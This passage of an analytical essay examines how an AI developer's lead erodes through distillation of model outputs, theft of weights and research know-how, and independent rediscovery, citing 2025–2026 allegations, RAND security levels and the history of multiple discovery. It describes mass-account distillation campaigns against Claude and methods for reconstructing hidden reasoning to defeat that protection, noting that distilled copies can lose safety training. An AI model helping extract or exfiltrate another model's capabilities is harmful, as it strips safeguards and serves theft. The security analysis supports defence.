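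A follower can also use a teacher to write practice problems or grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used these 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The university's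 researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A model trained on a leader's answers learns only what the questions bring out, and training it still takes compute. Anthropic says extracting abilities on a large scale requires advanced chips, and uses this as one of its arguments for export controls.

### How much ability transfers

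Early results suggested that models trained on a stronger model's outputs mostly learned to copy its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the small models' answers, but the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on harder tests.

A model can learn more from a stronger model's worked reasoning than from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek compared the two methods in the paper that accompanied its model R1 in January 2025, starting each time from the same Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). After reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and science, the model solved 47 percent of the questions on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After training on R1's worked solutions instead,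 it solved 72.6 percent. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas a rival copying from an American company would usually get less of it.

More capable student models may gain less from imitating a teacher model. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers trained students of four sizes to match a teacher's probabilities and measured how much their scores changed, in percentage points, on olympiad-level mathematics and short programming tasks.

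| Student's parameters | Change in mathematics | Change in programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The 4-billion-parameter student had plenty of room to improve, since it scored only 48 percent in mathematics. But DeepSeek's student, four times the size of the largest one here, still gained a great deal from R1's solutions, so size alone doesn't determine how much a student can learn.

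The type of teacher also matters. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes students with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise and label text. The student of a reasoning model scored 18.7 points higher on summaries than an untrained copy. The student of an equally large non-reasoning model gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. A third student, trained on a larger set of artificial examples, was the best of the three at labelling.

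*Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) adds that the same reasoning data can help one student model more than another, depending on how well the data fits what the model can already do. Followers therefore need skilled researchers to choose and adapt what they copy. Economists call the ability to understand and use other people's knowledge "absorptive capacity".

Most of these student models are tiny, so the experiments don't measure how much a company with a model close to the frontier gains by copying a slightly better one, which is the case that matters most for a lead. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, argues that a frontier model's outputs give a student's reasoning an efficient start, but that larger gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. It also suggests that Chinese laboratories probably wouldn't slow down much without those outputs.

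### Hiding the reasoning

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini usually show customers a final answer, sometimes with a short summary of the model's reasoning, and keep the full reasoning hidden. Researchers have tested whether hiding the reasoning protects the companies from rivals.

In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the final answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They then trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reconstructed reasoning. It scored 8.93 percentage points higher on school-level mathematics, and 6.40 points higher on a harder test, than a student trained on the final answers alone.

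*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers expanded the models' short summaries into longer reasoning and trained a student model on it. After a round of reinforcement learning, the student performed about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. The researchers could not train students of more than three billion parameters this way, and they did not test the companies' strongest models, partly for safety reasons. On this evidence, hiding the reasoning makes copying take some extra work but doesn't prevent it.

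A company could also alter the reasoning it shows so that rivals learn less by training on it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing the few sentences that matter most in a chain of reasoning, and student models trained on the altered text did worse than those trained on the original. But customers who read the reasoning to check an answer would also see the text the company had deliberately damaged.

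### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think through a problem before answering. It published graphs in which accuracy on the AIME math exam rose with more training and with more time to think. It also published o1's full reasoning for a few sample problems, but it hid the model's reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It did not publish the weights or the details of the training method. Rivals could still learn that reinforcement learning worked for this purpose, that more thinking time improved accuracy, and roughly what the reasoning looked like.

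DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November and the finished R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1. The R1 paper describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, built from DeepSeek's general language model V3. The company gave V3 problems with answers that a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand worked examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples.

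That same month, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers by OpenAI models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders cannot verify this because DeepSeek did not release the data.

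DeepSeek's training method is easier to check. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley working on a project called TinyZero reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Their result makes DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero more believable, but it does not rule out other sources for the examples used to train R1.

Even if DeepSeek's account is entirely accurate, the company had seen o1 before it finished R1. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had already published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1 and had applied that method to mathematics. The o1 announcement may have saved DeepSeek a long search, or it may only have encouraged the company to spend more on work it had already begun. A follower without that experience would have learned much less from the announcement's graphs.

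DeepSeek then published R1's weights and let users see its reasoning. Anyone who wanted a reasoning model to copy no longer needed o1.

### Allegation and measurement

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, according to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

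American security agencies went further in September with an advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Chinese government called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use.

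Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but only Anthropic can inspect most of that evidence. Its post doesn't estimate how much distillation improved any Chinese model, and the agencies inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The amount of text a rival collects is a poor guide to how much it can learn from it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in the main training of V3. That could not supply most of a model's general knowledge. But the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth training on, so a small, well-chosen set may still teach a valuable skill.

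The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has the same difficulty. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build it. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the Americans were ignoring how little time separated the two countries' releases, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A short interval is some evidence against copying the newest model, since Moonshot would have needed time to collect its answers and train on them, but it does not rule out copying earlier models. It may also be hard to identify which model was copied, because the best open-weight models are now strong enough for developers to distil from them instead of from Claude or GPT, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*.

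An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to compare the same model trained with and without answers from American models, but neither side has published such a comparison.

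### Whether copying can lead to overtaking

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden his company's AI division to distil other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. Liang Wenfeng warned in 2024 that if China did not move from imitation to originality, it would "forever be a follower".

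A model trained on a leader's outputs learns things the leader's model can already do, so copying alone may not help a follower overtake. But a follower can spend the money it saves by copying on original research, as DeepSeek has done with its more efficient model designs. Copying therefore makes overtaking harder only if it replaces that research.

The limit might also disappear if the copied skill were AI research itself. AI Under Heaven notes that if China could distil a system capable of recursive self-improvement, it would never need to copy the United States again. The three campaigns Anthropic described in February already targeted coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over many steps, all of which AI research requires. The follower would still need the compute to run the copied system. A leader could prevent such copying by keeping its best AI research system for its own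 use.

### What withholding costs

If a leader sells each model six months after building it and a follower needs four months to copy it, the follower is ten months behind the leader's best system, although customers see a gap of only four months. If the leader never sold its best system, followers could not distill it, but they could still make progress in other ways. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that restricting or delaying American releases would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories, and that the large technology companies would be affected least because they have plenty of their own data.

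Davidson warned that refusing to sell loses revenue and may drive customers to rivals. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 cost $15, so many buyers already had a cheaper alternative. The leader would also learn less from its customers, which in Sytsma's model would weaken the feedback between using AI and improving it.

Selling only to trusted customers is difficult. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but it says resellers get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts, including one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Stricter rules also affect legitimate customers. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's advanced models in 2026, access suffered worldwide, according to Financial Express' *28.8 mn Claude interactions, 25,000 accounts*.

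A leader with an aligned system has a further reason to deploy it, since withholding it would delay whatever medicines, inventions or advice it could provide. But wide deployment could help a rival build a dangerous system. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites research in which distilled models often lost their teachers' safety training, so a rival might copy much of an aligned system's ability without its alignment.

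A leader can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing what its AI produces and keeping the AI itself private. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can use the theorems without access to the model. Rivals learned that an AI could produce such work, and they can train on the manuscripts, but they can't use the model to generate more examples or see its failed attempts.

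A leader can release a theorem while keeping the system that found it private, and it might be able to do the same with a drug, because people can use either without talking to the system. A tutor, a doctor's assistant or an AI that manages a factory has to answer people's questions as they arise. A rival could collect the same kind of answers that customers pay for and train its own system on them.

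## Theft of models, code and know-how

A rival that trains on the answers of the leader's AI gets an imperfect imitation of it, while a thief can get the AI itself or the methods behind it. How much the theft shortens the lead depends on what the thief takes and whether it has the compute and people to use it.

### What a thief gains

A thief with a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

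An aligned AI might refuse to work for a thief, but the thief can retrain it, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence's alignment would survive that. The thief might not need to retrain it if the stolen version has no safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on AI companies' defences, reports that companies commonly keep such versions for research and testing. These internal models may also be more capable than anything on sale, so a thief could have the leader's next product before its release.

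A thief can use the techniques in stolen code and research notes in every model it trains afterwards, though it can't run a technique as it could a stolen model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, examines the techniques and know-how that make AI better or cheaper to build. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a follower whose algorithms are two years behind would need about nine times the leader's compute to train an equally good model. Stealing the missing techniques would remove that handicap.

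Situational Awareness suggested that America's algorithmic lead over China might within a few years be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. At the same rate, that is about two to four years of discoveries. But a training method is of little use to a thief without compute, data and skilled engineers, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

Some know-how exists only in people's heads. An engineer who has run large training jobs can recognise problems that no document describes, and can take that experience to a new employer. Other secrets are simple enough to give away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found little connection between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, which someone could have explained over the phone.

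### Why one theft of weights wears off

Suppose a follower's best model is as good as the one the leader had 18 months ago. The follower then steals a model that the leader finished three months ago, which cuts its lag to three months. The table shows how the lag changes if the leader keeps improving.

| Months since the theft | Thief only runs the model | Thief improves it at half the leader's speed | Thief improves it at the leader's speed |
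|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months behind | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 18 | 10.5 | 3 |

In the first case, the benefit lasts 15 months, because by then the follower's own research, still 18 months behind the leader's, has produced a model as good as the stolen one. The follower may have kept pace until the theft by imitating what the leader had already shown to work. It would not have learned from this how to improve a model more advanced than any it had built, and it would also need the compute to train a successor.

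A thief that can't improve the model it stole could steal again. If it took the leader's newest model every six months, it would never fall much more than six months behind, however little research it did. To keep a longer lead, the leader has to stop nearly every attempted theft.

### How well the companies are protected

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably withstand.

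| Level | Attackers the system could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Rival governments would almost certainly treat a superintelligence as a top priority, so its owner would need SL5 security. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet reach this level and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

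The companies don't publish a security level that outsiders can check. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. These estimates are informal, but none suggests that a company could keep out a determined major state.

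Companies have made plans to improve their security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protection of model weights among the elements shared by twelve developers' policies. But according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated forum post, only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and it did not seem on track to do so before AI dramatically sped up AI research. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this goal. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force, which is outside the companies, is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that they could adopt. It also says that laboratory security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

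Ideas are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few closely watched machines, and most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. But the ideas are in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting ideas from leading state agencies could mean government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and dividing the work so that few people know all of it. A leading project that did this would leak less but probably discover less, because its researchers would learn less from each other.

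### Known cases

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reported leaks of Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

The case with the clearest legal outcome is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. They would have helped a rival build the systems for training models, but did not contain a finished model.

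While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. The company wrote in a document that it had experience with Google's system and "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

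Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", but the standard sentence would have been no more than six months. Such penalties may deter an employee who hopes to start a business, but would do little to deter a government that could protect or reward the thief.

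In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI found the device, used its own models to help trace it, and dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is an allegation, and the complaint does not explain how he might have intended to use any recordings.

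Suppliers and contractors can also expose a company's secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, but that gave it much less than a copy of the weights would have. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that hackers also broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, and in some cases reached confidential data and partly built models. A second breach, through an outside cloud provider, followed within weeks.

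There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a state obtained the weights of a leading unreleased model. This is only weak evidence that no state has, because national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Whether automation would make theft rarer

Kokotajlo expects theft to become much rarer once AI does the research, partly because, as Bostrom argued, rivals would have no employees to recruit. He also thinks a company could stop its own AIs from leaking far more easily than an industry can stop its people. He expects a leader a few months ahead in an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack as well. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspects that they account for only a small part of diffusion and that selling and announcing products matters more.

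An automated laboratory would still need its owners to decide what the AI should work on, and people to maintain the buildings and supply the equipment until robots could. The device at OpenAI was in a room where executives met, and a company run mostly by AI might still have such a room. Its executives would probably know less technical detail than today's researchers, so a spy would learn less from them.

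The opposing argument is that automation would put nearly everything worth stealing in one place. A thief who takes the weights from a laboratory staffed by people doesn't get the researchers who can build the next model. If the model itself does the research, the thief gets that ability too. Aschenbrenner therefore thought it would be even worse for China to steal such a model than to steal algorithms.

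The thief's progress would then depend mainly on its compute. With a third of the leader's chips, it could run about a third as many automated researchers and would probably fall further behind, though more slowly than if it could not improve the stolen model. With more chips than the leader, it might take the lead. A stolen automated researcher would therefore be most dangerous if the thief were a state that already had large data centres.

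Such a state could also put a great deal of money and staff into stealing it. RAND cited a statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Those resources are spread across many targets, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power could concentrate them on one.

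Concentrating the work among fewer people and machines also helps the defender. In 2024, some of RAND's experts wanted companies to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others said this was infeasible or unnecessary. A laboratory that needed few human researchers could do this with much less disruption to its work. It could also keep its code and research records on the same isolated machines as the weights. The leader's AI could find flaws in its defences before a weaker rival did, although the leader would still have to repair them.

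Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for a laboratory that has automated its research and pulled ahead. The laboratory would be more vulnerable to theft before that, when its models could already help build their successors but hundreds of people still had access to its secrets. If the reports from 2026 are right, the leading companies are entering that period with defences designed to stop criminals rather than states.

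RAND estimated that some of the strongest security measures could take years to put in place, partly because companies may have to redesign their data centres. If the takeoff lasted only months, a leader would need to have started on them well before it knew it was winning.

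## Independent discovery by rival projects

Even if the leading project stopped every leak, a rival could work out the same secret independently. How long the secret lasted would depend on how many others were looking for it and how close they were. The best evidence comes from the history of multiple discovery. Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) defines this as two or more scientists or inventors independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention.

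### The case that most discoveries are multiple

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out evolution by natural selection.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes another of Merton's arguments, that scientists worry so much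 about being first because they know others are close behind. On this view, when only one person makes a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it.

Lemley (2011), a law professor, extended the argument to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He wrote that almost all significant inventions came from two or more teams working separately at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, applied for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, who had worked independently. Lemley thought inventors converge because they respond to the same demand and changes in supply. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper, many people would try to build portable versions of existing devices. Inventors also build on the same earlier steps, and the laws of physics allow only certain designs to work.

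### Doubts about the lists

Whether two people made the same discovery is often a matter of judgement. INSEAD Knowledge notes that even people with the same idea may have reached and described it differently. Lemley called the steamboat a classic example of independent invention, although Robert Fulton got his patent decades after other claimants. Lemley also said that James Watt contributed a particular way of building a steam engine, not the concept. A project that has only the concept may still be years behind one with a working version.

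In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's account of Watt, Edison, the Wright brothers and other famous inventors. Lemley rejected their criticisms in *Lemley Responds* (2011). Settling these cases would not show how common multiple discovery is, because people remember famous inventions and forget thousands of others. According to Heleo, Ogburn and Thomas said further research could considerably extend their list of multiple discoveries, but even a much longer list would not show how many discoveries had only one discoverer.

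The people on these lists were also rarely isolated from each other. Ione describes discoveries as products of continuing exchange between scientists who may never have seen each other's results but had read the same books and heard about the same problems. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that simultaneous invention became more common as more people gained access to the same knowledge. The lists therefore show that rivals who share most of their knowledge often find the same next step. They are weaker evidence about a rival cut off from the leader's work for several years.

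### Chance and the Poisson model

Researchers would also sometimes make the same discovery independently if they tried things at random. If there were a thousand possible discoveries and a thousand successful attempts, each landing on one of them by chance, about 368 discoveries would never be made, 368 would be made once, and 264 would be made two or more times. About 42 percent of the 632 discoveries made would have been made more than once, although no particular discovery was inevitable.

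The historian of science Derek Price suggested describing discoveries this way, using the Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of times that people make a given discovery, the chance that nobody makes it is e^−μ, and the chance that exactly one person or team makes it is μe^−μ. The share of made discoveries that are made more than once is therefore

(1 − e^−μ − μe^−μ) / (1 − e^−μ)

| Average times made (μ) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of those made |
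|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Researchers can fit the model to a list that contains only multiples by comparing the numbers of discoveries with two discoverers, three discoverers, and so on. With μ at 1, there should be three times as many doubles as triples. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his papers, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the lists collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found the most support for chance and somewhat less for the theory that the spirit of the age produces discoveries.

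Simonton concluded that many possible discoveries never happen and that progress is largely undetermined. He also thought the lists might miss many discoveries that had only two or three discoverers. If they miss more with two than with three, the fitted value of μ is too high, and the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is larger than the model implies.

The model wrongly treats every discovery as equally likely. It also leaves out communication, although many researchers give up on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it.

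### How often researchers find the same thing

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count multiple discoveries across a whole field instead of collecting famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, this implies that the chance of being beaten is about 2.5 percent per project.

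Structural biology gives a better count because researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, usually before publication. Hill and Stein used the database to identify teams working separately on closely related proteins, and found that more than one team had worked on 2.9 percent of proteins. In the Poisson model, that share corresponds to a μ of about 0.06.

Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other papers regularly cite together in the same brackets, on the theory that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million biomedical papers in PubMed, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. The paired papers had similar texts and often appeared one after the other in the same journal issue, which is one way journals acknowledge a simultaneous discovery. But the method can only detect pairs in which both papers have at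 least five citations, and it needs the full text of several papers that cite both. It therefore misses many simultaneous discoveries and can't give a reliable overall rate.

Patent records show even less overlap. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02 percent of successful applications. But Lemley cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. Both figures could be right, because companies sue over the small minority of patents valuable enough for others to want the same invention.

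Important ideas seem to attract more discoverers. Clancy reports that proteins studied by more than one team got 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and that the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that the main line of scientific progress would probably survive the loss of any one researcher, but many of the details would not. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered are the most likely to be lost, because few people have a reason to look for them.

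### The wait between two discoveries

The length of a lead depends on how long the first discoverer was alone, which a count of independent discoveries does not measure. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the discoveries in most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases were made within the same decade. A historian might reasonably call that simultaneous, but a ten-year lead in AI would be enormous.

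The same μ, the average number of times a field makes each discovery, can produce very different leads. If μ is 2 over 20 years and attempts succeed at a steady rate, the average wait for a repeat is ten years. If the field does the same amount of work in one year, the average wait is six months.

Clancy uses the measured rates to estimate how long an abandoned idea would go unpublished. If others have a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. For an important idea, he supposes an annual chance of 10 percent, which lowers the 20-year figure to 12 percent. Even then, half of such ideas would remain unpublished for more than six years.

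A leader would also have more than one secret. Suppose it has ten, and a follower working on all of them at once takes two years on average to find each one. On average, the follower would find five in about 1.3 years but need almost six years to find all ten. It would catch up much sooner if it needed only some of them, or found substitutes. Lemley argues, for example, that Watt's patent pushed other inventors to try different steam engine designs, one of which made steam power practical.

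### How secrecy affects rediscovery

The measured rates of rediscovery come mostly from fields where researchers publish. Publication reduces rediscovery because researchers usually move on once they see that a problem is solved. When the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it granted the patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent. A rival unaware of the leader's discovery would have no reason to stop looking for it, so rivals might rediscover a secret at a higher rate than those measured.

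However, isolation also sends researchers in different directions. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 percent. The topics the two sides published on grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then consulted a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

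It isn't clear how much the Americans lost by this. Clancy notes that the collapse of the Soviet Union did not greatly change how many papers mathematicians published or how often others cited them, possibly because the most important results had already crossed the border or because both sides had found them.

Secrecy would therefore do more to protect a leading AI project's ideas that rivals had no reason to look for than its solutions to problems that every project was trying to solve.

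### Rival AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI laboratories have more in common than the two sides had in either war. They train similar models on much of the same public text, hire from the same universities and from each other, and compete on the same tests. These conditions make rediscovery more likely, and several recent results appeared very close together.

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. The two companies had trained their models in much the same way, without the more elaborate methods that many researchers expected to need, such as searching through a tree of possible steps. Neither could have copied this from the other's release, but both had already seen o1. This shows how quickly capable rivals can converge after a demonstration, but it is little evidence of how long they would have taken without one.

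In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, by writing proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. The competition's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

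The results were independent in that the two companies had not shared their unpublished methods. But both used reinforcement learning on language models and gave them a lot of computation to reason with, and DeepMind had already shown in 2024 that AI could reach the silver-medal standard. The two-day gap between their reports doesn't show how far apart the companies were, because the date of the competition determined when both could report a result. One of them may have had a good enough model months before the other. In November, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that it said could also reach gold on the same problems. By then, DeepSeek knew this was possible and the solutions were public.

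A better test came in February 2026 with First Proof, when a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research and gave AI developers about a week before releasing the answers. OpenAI said at least five of its proofs were probably correct, after deciding that a sixth was wrong. Google DeepMind reported that most of its expert reviewers accepted six of its proofs. Only three problems were among both OpenAI's five and DeepMind's six.

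If each company's successes had fallen at random among the ten problems, the expected overlap would also have been three. Ten problems are far too few to show that the successes were random, and each company selected or arranged its own expert checks. Still, the two companies had roughly equal overall results, and each solved problems that the other did not. Rivals with similar AI can make many different discoveries, so a follower may lack some of the leader's results but have useful ones of its own.

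### Discoveries only a superintelligence could make

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on a problem. He warned that nobody knew how many researchers were enough, because historians usually count only those who solved a problem, not those who tried and failed. He thought that with fewer people working on a problem, a discovery might be "anything but inevitable".

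Only a few projects can afford to build the most advanced AI, so only a few may be seriously searching for each of the leader's secrets. Automated researchers would increase the amount of searching, but a million copies of one model would probably try similar ideas and overlook the same ones. If two projects had similar AIs, each would quickly find what the other found by systematic work, and both might miss an idea that a differently trained system would notice. Lemley observes that inventions with only one inventor often result from an accident or an experimental mistake, which a rival cannot plan to repeat.

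A superintelligence could also make discoveries that no human research group was close to making. Merton thought that one scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. A superintelligence might do the work of so many that human researchers would take centuries to catch up. Its discoveries could then stay secret until a rival had a comparable AI, which could repeat many of them by working on the same problems.

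The secrets that matter most for the length of the lead are therefore the ones the leader needed to build superintelligence. The leader would have found them using people and weaker AI, which its rivals also have. Rivals would be least likely to find such a secret if it depended on an idea that looked unpromising but that the leader happened to test, or on an experiment too large for anyone else to run.

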